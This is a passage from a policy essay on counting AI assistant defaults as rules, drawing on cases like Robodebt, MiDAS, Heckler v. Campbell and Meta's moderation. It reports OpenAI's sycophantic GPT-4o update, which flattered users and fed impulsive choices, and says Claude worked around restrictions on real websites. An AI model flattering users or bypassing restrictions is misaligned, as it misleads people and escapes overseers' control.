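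The system made as many as 11,000 errors a month and hundreds of thousands in all, according to a newspaper report that Citron cites. The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. In a sample of files, state auditors found at least one error in 72 percent of the food stamp applications and 41 percent of the Medicaid cases. These figures are much higher than the error rate for decisions, presumably because a file can contain a mistake without leading to the wrong decision.

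Caseworkers in Colorado checked the computer's recommendations in individual cases and issued the final decisions. Citron blames their failure to catch the errors partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. But even caseworkers who knew about a fault could not remove it. They entered fictitious data to get the right result for a claimant, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Each workaround could help one claimant, but the faulty rule still applied to the next. Newspapers reported the problem with the cancer patients' benefits, but the state still took about two years to fix it.

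Claimants were even less likely to find the fault, because they could not readily tell whether the system had their facts wrong or was applying a bad rule. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months. Citron suspects that the invalid rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less catastrophic.

Citron describes a similar problem with the federal No Fly list. Matching software compared travelers' names with a database of suspected terrorists and often failed to distinguish between similar names. Between 2003 and January 2006, tens of thousands of matches reached the federal screening center, and more than half were misidentifications. One Army major shared a name with a man convicted in a bomb plot. Officials pulled the major aside more than fifteen times, although he had repeatedly filed claims for redress. His claims concerned only his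 own case, but the problem was in how the software compared names.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a single arithmetic shortcut produced hundreds of thousands of false debt claims. The welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported to it with annual income figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but if people did not supply payslips or other details, the agency divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

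Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. This average makes it look as if she hid A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, so the agency asks her to pay back money she was entitled to.

The scheme began with a pilot in 2015 and ran at large scale from 2016 until November 2019. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. An ordinary error rate doesn't capture the problem well because averaging alone could not establish any of the debts, even though some of these people may have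 owed something.

People who appealed could win, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided that averaging did not prove a debt, and he did so again in later cases. The agency neither appealed nor stopped averaging, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn from them. Madeleine Masterton then challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The agency recalculated the debt as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The practice ended only after another recipient, Deanna Amato, pressed on with a similar case and the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt had no lawful basis.

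Individual review therefore gave the right answer at least two years before the rule changed. But the level of counting was only partly to blame. Everyone involved knew the scheme would affect a great many people, since the government was relying on the savings. The Royal Commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the pilot, that averaging might not be lawful. A rule-level count would have justified a review, but the reviewers would have needed the power to stop the scheme.

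Michigan's unemployment agency made some of the same mistakes with MiDAS, fraud-detection software it began using in October 2013. MiDAS could also spread a worker's earnings evenly across weeks in which the worker had earned nothing. When records seemed to conflict, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that people didn't check after they stopped claiming benefits. If no reply came within about ten days, the system could find the person guilty of fraud and demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

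Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports the results of the state's review of these cases. The software alone had made 40,195 findings of fraud by August 2015, and 85 percent of them were wrong. Even when employees took some part, as they did in another 22,589 findings, 44 percent were wrong. Together, these amount to roughly 44,000 false findings in 22 months. Employee involvement may have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Lawyers who heard similar stories from many clients, and a federal lawsuit filed in 2015, helped to expose the pattern.

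All these systems made or supported decisions under public law, so reviewers could compare the rule with a statute and find it wrong. No statute settles whether an assistant should recommend equal shares. The failures also don't show that a large number of affected people is the best sign of a bad rule, since Colorado's rule about cancer patients would have been just as unlawful if it had affected only twelve women. They do show that reviewers who see one file at a time have trouble finding a fault that is in every file, and more trouble removing it.

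### Appeals over single posts

Social media platforms are closer to AI developers, because they are private companies that apply their own rules to enormous numbers of people. Many scholars and regulators see content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove or restrict, as something like a court system, in which moderators apply written rules to one post after another and users who disagree can appeal. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, calls this picture misleading and incomplete. It leads regulators to assume that giving each user more procedural rights is the best way to hold platforms accountable. Douek argues that correcting individual errors cannot govern a system this large and changeable, and that the law should address the decisions made "upstream of any individual case".

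To illustrate an upstream decision, suppose a platform's software scores every post from 0 to 100 for likely harassment and deletes those that score above 90. A manager lowers the limit to 80, and deletions rise from 100,000 a day to 300,000. The people who wrote the extra 200,000 posts can all appeal, and moderators may restore the posts that should not have been deleted. But nobody deciding an appeal considers whether 80 is a sensible limit. The target of a harassing post that scored 79 may not be able to appeal, because the platform did not delete the post.

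A review on Jotwell, where law professors recommend recent scholarship, connects this argument to the legal distinction between individual decisions and general rules. The reviewer read an earlier draft as arguing that people who want to improve content moderation should learn from administrative law instead of courts.

Kate Klonick, another scholar of online speech, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). In an extract published by the Berkman Klein Center, Klonick objects that labeling some things systemic and others not doesn't amount to systems thinking. This is a useful warning for anyone who wants to count across a rule, because calling 2 million conversations one decision does not make them one. Anyone defending that count has to point to something that connects the conversations. On the imaginary platform, this is the limit that the manager changed, and in an AI assistant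 it is usually the trained model.

### An update to every conversation

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, showed how strong that connection can be. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put too much weight on pleasing users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, the standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release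 measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

The company finished releasing the update on April 25. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behavior, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default could not suit all of them. That figure is an upper limit on how many people the update could have reached in a week. Many of them did not use the model during those few days, or used it for something like a recipe, where flattery would have made little difference.

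Each rating in this episode came from one user judging one answer, and people often like an answer that agrees with them. An evaluator who looked only at single conversations had some reason to think the update was an improvement. The problem was easier to see when people compared many conversations and found that the assistant praised nearly everything. OpenAI also applied the fix to the whole rule, replacing the model without reviewing hundreds of millions of conversations.

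The episode is also a partial answer to Cha's point about personalization. ChatGPT gave different users different answers, and some users had its memory feature switched on, but a single change in training could still push the answers in the same direction. It can therefore be worth counting affected people across the whole rule even when no two users see the same words.

### What if everyone did that?

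People sometimes judge a single act by imagining that many others do the same. Walking across a new lawn does no visible damage, but a parent may stop a child by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, tested whether people reason this way.

In one of their stories, people fish in a shared lake, and a new kind of hook would let them catch many more fish. The fish will survive if a few people use the hook but die out if many do. One person wants to switch. The researchers varied how many others also wanted to use the new hook, but that one person's switch did no harm in either version. Participants found the switch less acceptable when many others were interested. Children showed a similar pattern.

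This result is hard to explain if people judge an act only by its own consequences, which were the same in both versions. A fixed rule against the new hook would not easily explain it either, because such a rule would have condemned the switch equally in both. The researchers propose that people imagine what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the act felt free to do it. Askell and colleagues ask something similar of Claude when they suggest imagining "all the people plausibly sending this message".

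The experiments describe how people judge, and people could be wrong to judge this way. The fishing story also involves a shared resource that collapses once use passes a certain point, whereas inheritance advice to one family doesn't usually use up something another family needs. Anyone who applies the finding to the inheritance default needs a further argument that separate effects on separate families add up.

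The most common reply to "what if everyone did that?" is that everyone won't. Someone at the lake can say this because switching hooks doesn't make anyone else switch. A developer can't say it about its own model, because the same model answers everybody. If the model recommends equal shares to one family, it is disposed to recommend them to every family that gives the same description. For the developer, answering the question therefore means forecasting what the model will do.

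Randomness in the answers makes little difference to this. Suppose the assistant recommends equal shares 80 percent of the time and division by need 20 percent of the time, even when families describe themselves identically. Its rule is then the 80–20 split. Nobody can predict what one family will hear, but across 2 million conversations the assistant will recommend equal shares in about 1.6 million. Likewise, a lawyer can make an exception for a single grieving client, but an assistant that would make it for one grieving user would make it for most users who sound the same.

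### Rules that nobody chose

One might object that a model's habit isn't a rule in the legal sense. The state boards in Denver issued an order, and the Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule as an agency "statement". If an assistant favors equal shares because of patterns in its training data, perhaps nobody at the company ever considered the matter. Holmes thought that people hurt by a general rule had some protection through their power over those who made it, but here nobody seems to have made it.

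Citron's examples show that people can make a rule without meaning to. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. On Florida's online application for public assistance, people chose their status from a menu, which in 2005 had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. The form was the only way to apply, and eligibility workers could not override it, so relatives caring for children could not apply for benefits that state law allowed them to claim, whether or not anyone had intended to exclude them.

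Training can have less predictable effects than programming. Askell and colleagues warn that teaching Claude even a narrow behavior often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. A model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't serve the user, might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. That trait, which the developer never chose, could then affect its answers on very different subjects. Similarly, when OpenAI rewarded answers that users rated highly, its model began to flatter users.

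The lack of a deliberate choice may matter for blame, but if anything it makes review more urgent, because a rule that someone proposed has had at least one person think about it. The developer also chooses what to train on, whether to release the model, and whether to keep a habit once somebody has pointed it out. If the developer learns that its assistant favors equal shares and leaves the model alone, equal shares becomes its policy, much as if it had written the rule.

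The objection does raise a practical difficulty about timing. An agency can publish a draft rule for comment because it knows what it is proposing. A developer can't do that with a habit it hasn't noticed in its assistant, and the assistant may not be able to report the habit accurately either. Before anyone can debate whether equal shares is a good default, someone has to test the assistant on a few hundred invented families and discover that it defaults to equal shares.

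## The case for counting at both levels

Counting at both levels gives each question to people who can answer it. Once testers have found that an assistant defaults to dividing an inheritance equally, a panel can debate whether it should, and a human reviewer can help the heir who would lose disability benefits. The developer uses the rule-level count to decide whether a default needs collective review, which happens only once. The assistant then applies the default freely, but passes a conversation to a person when the family's facts fall outside what the panel settled.

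On this view, the ten-thousandth ordinary family needs no escalation because the panel has already considered families like it, even though the running total passed 1,000 long before. The estate with 5,000 heirs does need individual review, because the panel had ordinary families in mind and never settled how to weigh age, health and past gifts among thousands of people. The number of people affected therefore matters mostly for the rule, and whether a person should step into a single conversation usually depends on its facts.

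### A table of jobs and a hearing for each claimant

American disability benefits have worked roughly this way since 1978. To qualify, people must be unable to do their old job or, given their age, education and work experience, any other substantial work in the national economy. Eligibility therefore depends on both the claimant and the economy. Vocational experts used to testify at hearings about which jobs a claimant could do, and critics complained that they treated similar people differently. The government then issued a table that shows whether enough suitable jobs exist for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience.

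Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, applied for benefits in 1979. An administrative law judge found that she was 52, had a limited education and had done only unskilled jobs. He also found that she could still do "light work", which can involve lifting up to 20 pounds. According to the table, enough jobs existed for someone with those characteristics, so he ruled that she was not disabled. A federal appeals court reversed the ruling because the government had not identified specific jobs that she could do.

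In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the use of the table in an opinion by Justice Powell. Campbell had a right to a hearing on facts about herself, such as how much she could lift. But the types and numbers of jobs in the economy were "not unique to each claimant", so the government could determine them as fairly in one rulemaking as by calling an expert to every hearing. People filed about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 1981, slightly more than the number of conversations in the inheritance example, and more than 250,000 of them required a hearing.

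The regulations also allow a judge to apply the table only when it describes the claimant accurately. The judge must not use its age categories mechanically in borderline cases and must consider limitations that it leaves out. Claimants can therefore dispute the facts about themselves and whether the table fits them, but they can't reopen the question of how many light jobs exist in the United States.

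Equal shares could play the same part for inheritances, with each conversation serving as the hearing. But unlike the number of jobs, which officials can check, the choice between equality and need depends partly on values. That is a reason to have a representative panel, rather than a group of experts, choose the inheritance default.

### A safety valve for a radio station

A rule can also describe someone's situation correctly and still serve no purpose in that case. WAIT, a Chicago radio station, broadcast on 820 kHz, one of the "clear channels" that the Federal Communications Commission reserved at night for stations serving remote areas with no local radio. WAIT had to go off the air at sunset because AM signals travel much farther after dark. It asked for a waiver and proposed an antenna that would direct its signal away from the areas the rule protected. The Commission returned the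 application as unacceptable, partly because the plan would break its rules.

In the D.C. Circuit's *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), Judge Leventhal found this reasoning startling, since everyone who asks for a waiver concedes that their plan would otherwise break the rule. He wrote that an agency's freedom to govern by general rules is "intimately linked to the existence of a safety valve procedure". The agency need not rethink its policy for every applicant, but it must take a "hard look" at a request with good supporting evidence. Leventhal thought a limited safety valve would let the agency enforce the rule more strictly, because a rule that ignores hardship is more likely to be undercut. He also wanted exceptions to follow a standard, so that officials could not grant them on a whim.

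The court told the Commission to reconsider and explain its decision, but did not grant the waiver. Judge Danaher dissented, pointing out that the owners had known when they bought the station that it could broadcast only by day.

Under Leventhal's approach, a family that wants different advice from the assistant only has to explain why the reasons for defaulting to equal shares don't hold in its case. It doesn't have to prove that equal shares is a bad default.

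### Who does what

Both cases depend on dividing the work among what Strandburg calls agenda setters, rulemakers and adjudicators. In the disability system, Congress set the goals, the department wrote the table, and the judges applied it to claimants. For inheritances, the panel could set the goals, the developer's staff could turn them into a default, and the assistant and its human reviewers could handle individual families' cases.

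Strandburg stresses that these groups have to explain their work to one another. Rulemakers often discover gaps in a draft while writing its justification, and outsiders may point out situations the drafters overlooked. If part of the work is automated, the rulemakers also have to decide in advance what the software and a person will each assess, and how to combine the results. Some speed limit laws show one way to combine them. They presume that anyone driving above the limit is driving unsafely, but let a judge make exceptions for a narrow range of emergencies. An inheritance default could likewise presume equal shares and list the kinds of facts that call for human judgment.

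Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, gives another reason to keep both levels. People object that algorithmic decisions offend human dignity, that the reasoning behind them may not be legitimate, and that they can be wrong or biased. Kaminski argues that no single form of regulation answers all three objections, and proposes combining individual due process rights with oversight of the whole system, run jointly by government and companies. Only individual rights fully address the objections about dignity and legitimate reasoning, and the oversight will fail unless it is accountable to the public and to those with a stake in the outcome.

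Kaminski's main example is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. According to a review on Jotwell, Article 22 of the law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the safeguards it requires include a right to human intervention. The two forms of governance can conflict, but they can also help each other. *Binary Governance* suggests that the public may find one person's account of bias more persuasive than an agency's statistics, and that such accounts could influence policy. The disabled heir's case could similarly help other families if the reviewer reports it to the people who maintain the default.

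### One post or one phrase

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already uses something like this arrangement when it leaves up newsworthy posts that may break its content rules. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* distinguishes "narrow" allowances, which cover one piece of content, from "scaled" ones, which may cover a phrase, for example, wherever it appears. Before sending a post to the company's policy team, reviewers consider factors such as whether it concerns politics and whether the country is at war or holding an election.

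| June to June | Newsworthiness allowances | Scaled allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 69 | 17 |
| 2023–2024 | 32 | 6 |
| 2024–2025 | 44 | 6 |

Meta had not added figures for the following year by September 2026. The figures count decisions, not the posts those decisions covered, so the 6 scaled allowances in the latest reported year may have kept far more posts online than the other 38 did.

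The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its content decisions, has separate procedures for posts and policies. In a case decision, it rules on whether particular content should stay up. For example, it upheld Meta's decision to leave up a video of Armenian prisoners of war as newsworthy. In a policy advisory opinion, the Board answers a question from Meta about a general policy.

In 2023 Meta asked its Oversight Board for an opinion on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta removed posts that used the word for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The Board reported in March 2024 that the word led to more removals than any other word or phrase under Meta's content rules, and recommended ending the blanket ban. An appeal over a single post could have restored that post, but it would not have required anyone to count the removals.

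Meta has to follow the Board's ruling on one post but may decline its recommendation about a policy that affects millions. This is nearly the reverse of the powers that a rule-level count would support.

### Reviewing the default

For the inheritance assistant, the process begins when the developer adopts the default or discovers that the model already has one. The developer estimates that the choice affects 2 million heirs a year and calls a panel. The panel sees the test results and what heirs would lose under each rule. Suppose it approves equal shares, lists the facts that should lead the assistant to refer a family to a person, and records that it expects such exceptions in about 1 percent of conversations.

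Developers have some experience with this kind of collective review. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project trained a new model to follow the public's values after about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for an AI in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organizers sought participants who roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and geography, and ran the vote on Polis, an online platform for finding out what large groups think. The exercise showed that a developer can use public input to train a model, although a panel on inheritances would need a much narrower question than which rules a chatbot should follow.

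*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a more recent study, from November 2026, in which AI agents represented the views of 746 people in discussions of AI policy. Participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness between the single model and direct participation. If people had rated the single model 50 out of 100 and direct participation 60, for instance, the agents would have scored about 58.

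Agents could make it practical to consult people about many defaults, including ones that depend on information a company can't publish. But in Prabhu's experiments, agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence. A panel of agents might therefore favor division by need even if most participants preferred equal shares, because the people who wanted division by need had written more effective instructions.

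### The disabled heir

Suppose the panel has approved equal shares, and a woman asks how to divide her father's estate among four children. She mentions that one brother has a disability and receives benefits that stop if his savings exceed a low limit. An outright share of $100,000 could end those benefits. The panel listed this situation as an exception, so the assistant explains the risk and sends the conversation to a human reviewer.

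The reviewer works out how this brother can receive his share without losing his benefits, perhaps through a trust that holds the money for him. The answer depends on the benefit, the state and the will, none of which the panel could have known.

### Counting the exceptions

The developer also records every exception and the reason for it. If hundreds of families have the same problem and reviewers keep giving the same answer, the developer can ask the panel to add that answer to the rule. The assistant might then ask every family whether any heir receives benefits and explain the usual options itself. This follows Leventhal's advice that the standard for granting exceptions is "best expressed in a rule".

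Suppose the panel agreed to reconsider the default of equal shares if exceptions reached 3 percent of conversations, or 60,000 a year. If exceptions reached that level for many unrelated reasons, families would probably differ more than the panel assumed. That would cast doubt on the default itself, and adding another clause wouldn't solve the problem.

The default should also go back to the panel when the model changes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for government agencies, which would specify when updating an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies and so requires a new procedure. A similar trigger would catch an update that moved the assistant from equal shares to division by need, a change that the instance-level count missed.

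A few serious events can justify a general change. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, even though it considered the impact of those actions minimal.

### Cases reserved for people

A record of exceptions includes only the cases someone noticed, so if the assistant overlooks most disabled heirs, the record will look reassuringly short. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose prospective benchmarking to find such errors in government systems. Under this method, an agency that adopts an AI tool has people decide a random sample of cases in the conventional way and compares their decisions with the tool's.

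One of their examples is Insight, software that the Social Security Administration uses to flag errors in draft disability decisions. The agency could turn Insight off for a random set of cases and compare those decisions with the ones made using it. The comparison could show whether the software improves accuracy or introduces bias, and whether the people who are supposed to supervise it simply accept its answers. Repeating the test would show whether the software still works after claimants or conditions change. It would also keep enough people in practice at deciding cases without the software.

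The developer could reserve 10,000 of the 2 million inheritance conversations. In these, the assistant would draft its usual answer, but a person who had not seen the draft would advise the family. If one family in a thousand has an heir whose benefits are at risk, the sample should contain about 10 such families. Suppose the advisers identify 10 and the assistant's drafts mention the problem in only 2. Each reserved conversation represents 200, so the assistant is probably missing about 1,600 of these families a year, while its record of exceptions contains only around 400. Because the sample is small, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 700 to 3,200, but even 700 would be a good reason to change how the assistant handles benefits.

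Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that the human decisions may be a flawed standard of comparison. People trained on Insight may learn to look only for the errors it flags, and so miss the same problems it does. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may search unusually hard for the software's mistakes, while supporters of the software may search less hard. Engstrom and Ho suggest using teams of people who had substantial experience before the software arrived.

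A private assistant raises further difficulties. The disability agency already had people deciding cases, but an AI developer would have to hire advisers. Families would also have to agree to let a stranger read about their relatives, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused. Engstrom and Ho criticize the Social Security Administration's evaluation of another tool for a similar weakness, because it compared offices that had volunteered to use the tool with offices that had declined.

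The comparison is also more informative about mistakes than about differences in values. If an adviser notices that an heir will lose benefits and the assistant doesn't, the assistant has made a mistake. If the adviser prefers division by need and the assistant recommends equal shares, they may have different values, and the panel has already made that choice.

### When everyone is an exception

Many families can give a reason for unequal shares, such as an illness, an unpaid loan or years of caring for a parent. An assistant that accepts all these reasons will rarely recommend equal shares, even if the panel approved them as the default. How the assistant grants exceptions is also a decision rule that may affect hundreds of thousands of people, so the panel needs to review the grounds for exceptions along with the default.

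WAIT's second court case shows why an agency may refuse an exception that seems harmless. The Commission reconsidered the station's request and denied it again, and this time the D.C. Circuit upheld the denial in *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1972). WAIT wanted to reach about 4.4 million people in Chicago at night. It conceded that its signal would cause slight interference across a region with about 2.2 million residents, but argued that they had other stations. The Commission replied that Chicago already had 25 nighttime services and that even minor interference was unwelcome as it added up. It also wanted to keep the channel available for future uses.

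WAIT offered to give up its nighttime hours if a better use for the channel appeared. The Commission worried about the precedent, and the court accepted that an agency could expect even a conditional waiver to create an interest that would be hard to remove later. A reviewer who sees one sympathetic family has less reason to think about precedent, but the running record shows how many other families have asked for the same exception.

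### The question nobody asked Campbell

The arrangement also fails if nobody recognizes that a case is unusual. Campbell got the individual hearing the law promised. Justice Brennan agreed that the table was valid but thought the judge had conducted the hearing badly. One doctor had reported that she could return to "light-duty work", and another that she could lift no more than 10 pounds. Campbell, who had no lawyer and limited English, said a doctor had warned her not to lift weights. The judge answered "Uh-huh" and soon remarked that she had stood up several times. He never asked how she did her shopping or how much she could lift.

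That fact could have decided the case, because the table would have entitled her to benefits if she could not do light work. The judge also failed to explore emotional problems that the table did not cover. The decision on Campbell's next application took these problems into account and found her disabled from January 1981. Brennan concluded that judges have a duty to ask about limitations that would take a claimant outside the table.

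An assistant would need to do the same. The woman in the example happened to mention her brother's benefits, but another user might not know that they matter. Before applying the default, the assistant can ask a few standard questions on topics such as benefits, disabilities and past care. Those questions will catch the exceptions the panel anticipated. For the others, the developer depends on the assistant noticing, the user objecting, or the case being one of those reserved for people.

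### A developer judging its own rules

In *Heckler* and *WAIT Radio*, a court could rule that an agency had erred. A private developer, by contrast, may choose the panel, write its question, select the evidence and decide whether to follow its advice. It may also decide which uses the approved rules cover. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a 2026 law review essay, notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude did not govern military deployments, where contracts set the limits.

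Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability, and calls for representative, transparent and accountable governance. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly would consider how fast AI should develop, but an independent body could also review defaults, as long as the developer gave it accurate records.

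Strandburg notes that laws against discrimination and fraud still apply to private decision systems, but many bad defaults would not violate those laws. Engstrom and Ho leave open who should decide to revise or retire a tool when the comparison goes badly, and they warn that agencies have more incentive to advertise successes than to look for failures. This is at least as true of a company selling an assistant. If the company committed to reconsidering the default when the exception rate reached 3 percent, and published that rate every month, outsiders could at least check whether it had kept the commitment.

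## When many separate answers are one decision

The count of 8 million heirs treats 2 million conversations as applications of one rule. A developer who preferred a smaller number could argue that the assistant gave 2 million separate answers to 2 million families. American agencies have made a similar defense in court, because they must usually consult the public before adopting a binding rule but not before deciding a single case or announcing a tentative policy.

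### One model and a hundred petitions

In 1981 McLouth Steel asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take the sludge from its plant in Trenton, Michigan, off the list of hazardous wastes. The EPA entered data about the sludge into a mathematical model, which predicted that lead and cadmium would contaminate groundwater. In 1986 the EPA refused the petition. McLouth complained that the model was really a rule and that the EPA had adopted it without properly inviting comments. The EPA answered that the model was only "one of many tools" it used to judge each petition.

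In the D.C. Circuit's *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas* (1988), Judge Williams gave this description little weight and examined how the agency had used the model. The agency had made about 100 final decisions on such petitions and could point to four in which it had rejected the model's prediction. In three, the data had been faulty, and in the fourth the agency still required the applicant to test every batch of waste with the model. None of the four showed that the agency would reconsider the model itself, and it was "simply unready to hear new argument" on how waste leads to contamination. The court therefore treated the model as a rule, although the agency had applied it to one company at a time.

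Williams added that a rule can settle one part of a decision and leave the rest open. An assistant could likewise apply a rule of equal shares and leave each family to work out who gets the house.

Lawyers say that a policy like this has binding practical effect. Under the D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), an agency document is binding in practice if it reads as binding or if the agency applies it that way. The document in that case let companies choose between two methods of calculating the danger from PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The court still found it binding because companies could not use any other method. Similarly, an assistant that offers every family a choice between equal shares and division by need may still be applying a rule if it never suggests that the heirs could bid for what they want.

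Courts don't apply this idea consistently. In *National Council for Adoption v. Blinken* (2021), the D.C. Circuit struck down guidance on the State Department's website about matching children with adoptive parents, but it asked whether the guidance had "legal effect" or whether the department meant it to have the force of law. Engstrom and Ho describe another case, in which the EPA promised not to bring enforcement actions against certain livestock operations for the time being. The court found no rule requiring public comment, even though the agency had given up nearly all its discretion. They also argue that agencies shouldn't have to seek comments on every algorithmic tool, because some tools only organize work and the procedure is slow.

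For a private developer, the useful part of *McLouth* is its method. Williams ignored the agency's label for the model, looked at a series of actual decisions, and asked what would have led the agency to decide differently.

### Software that stopped recommending release

Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, extends the idea of practical effect to software that officials have to use. Talbert, a data scientist and Army Reserve officer, would treat the design of such software as a possible rule if three conditions hold: officials must use the software for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests; its design limits, across cases, which legally permitted lines of reasoning they can follow; and those limits carry over into the official record that courts review. A change to screen layout wouldn't qualify if it left officials' options and the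 outcomes unchanged.

Talbert's main example is eCAT, the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, which examiners must use when they first decide a disability claim. It takes them through screens and required fields and turns their entries into a standard explanation of the decision. If the screens leave no room for an argument, the argument doesn't appear in the explanation, and a judge who later reads the file can't tell that the software kept it out. In one update, the Social Security Administration configured eCAT so that examiners could not inadvertently base a decision on one of the rules that go with the table of jobs in *Heckler*. Talbert says this changed how the regulation worked without amending it. But the word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency may only have been preventing a mistake, and Talbert concedes that eCAT is the less clear-cut of his two cases.

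Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk-assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people. Before June 5, 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and made referrals two-thirds less common, so the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. The Department of Homeland Security said it made the change to match an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

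Talbert cites an estimate from Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025) that the change cut releases, including releases on bond, by half, from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Because the change was sudden, Hausman could compare decisions made before and after it. Officers could still overrule the tool, but they had almost never done so when it recommended detention, and they did so only slightly more often after the change. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers who ordered release. Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of changes to the tool's flight-risk scores, but the combined effect was that, in every 1,000 decisions, about 50 people who would previously have gone free stayed in detention. Each decision still concerned one person and had an officer's name on it, so the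 instance-level count remained 1 for each decision.

The inheritance assistant would fail Talbert's test, since nobody has to use it and no court reviews its record. But Talbert's reason for distinguishing software from a series of individual decisions applies at least partly. The constraints in eCAT exist before an examiner opens a file, apply to every file, and don't change with the facts of a particular case. An assistant also brings its default to every conversation, but a family can argue with it, and a developer can measure how far its answer moves in response.

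### Ten thousand errors, scattered or together

Sharing a rule also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose an assistant makes n decisions, each with probability p of being wrong. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. It is 0 if an error in one case makes an error in another no more likely, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. The expected number of errors is np, and the variance of that number is

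n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ].

Here p(1−p) is the variance for a single decision. If errors are independent, the variances of the n decisions add up to n·p(1−p). Correlation adds an amount for every pair of decisions, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, so the factor in brackets can become very large. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the actual number of errors tends to fall from the expected number.

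For a million decisions with an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 31,500 |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 99,500 |

If the errors are independent, the total will almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300. If their correlation is 0.1, the standard deviation is three times the expected total, which can only happen if the total is usually small and occasionally huge. For example, a new version of the assistant might have a 9 percent chance of containing a fault that makes 11 percent of its answers wrong, and otherwise make no mistakes. The total would then be either zero or about 109,000.

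The expected number is 10,000 in every row. A shared rule therefore produces no more errors on average than separate judgments with the same error rate, so the rule-level count can't be defended on that ground. A shared rule does make both very bad and very good outcomes more likely. It also makes an error harder to escape by seeking other opinions. Suppose a family consults three advisers, each with a 1 percent chance of overlooking an heir's disability benefits. The chance that all three overlook them is one in a million if their errors are independent, but one in a hundred if they all rely on the same model and it always gives them the same answer.

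A single rule is easier to correct, however. OpenAI dealt with its sycophantic update by replacing one model, whereas 20,000 lawyers with the same bad habit would each have to unlearn it. It makes sense to examine the rule early because a disaster could be large and would be easy to prevent.

An error rate has no clear meaning for the part of the choice that depends on values. But if equal shares is a poor default, it is poor for most families who receive it, much as if ρ were close to 1.

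### A second opinion

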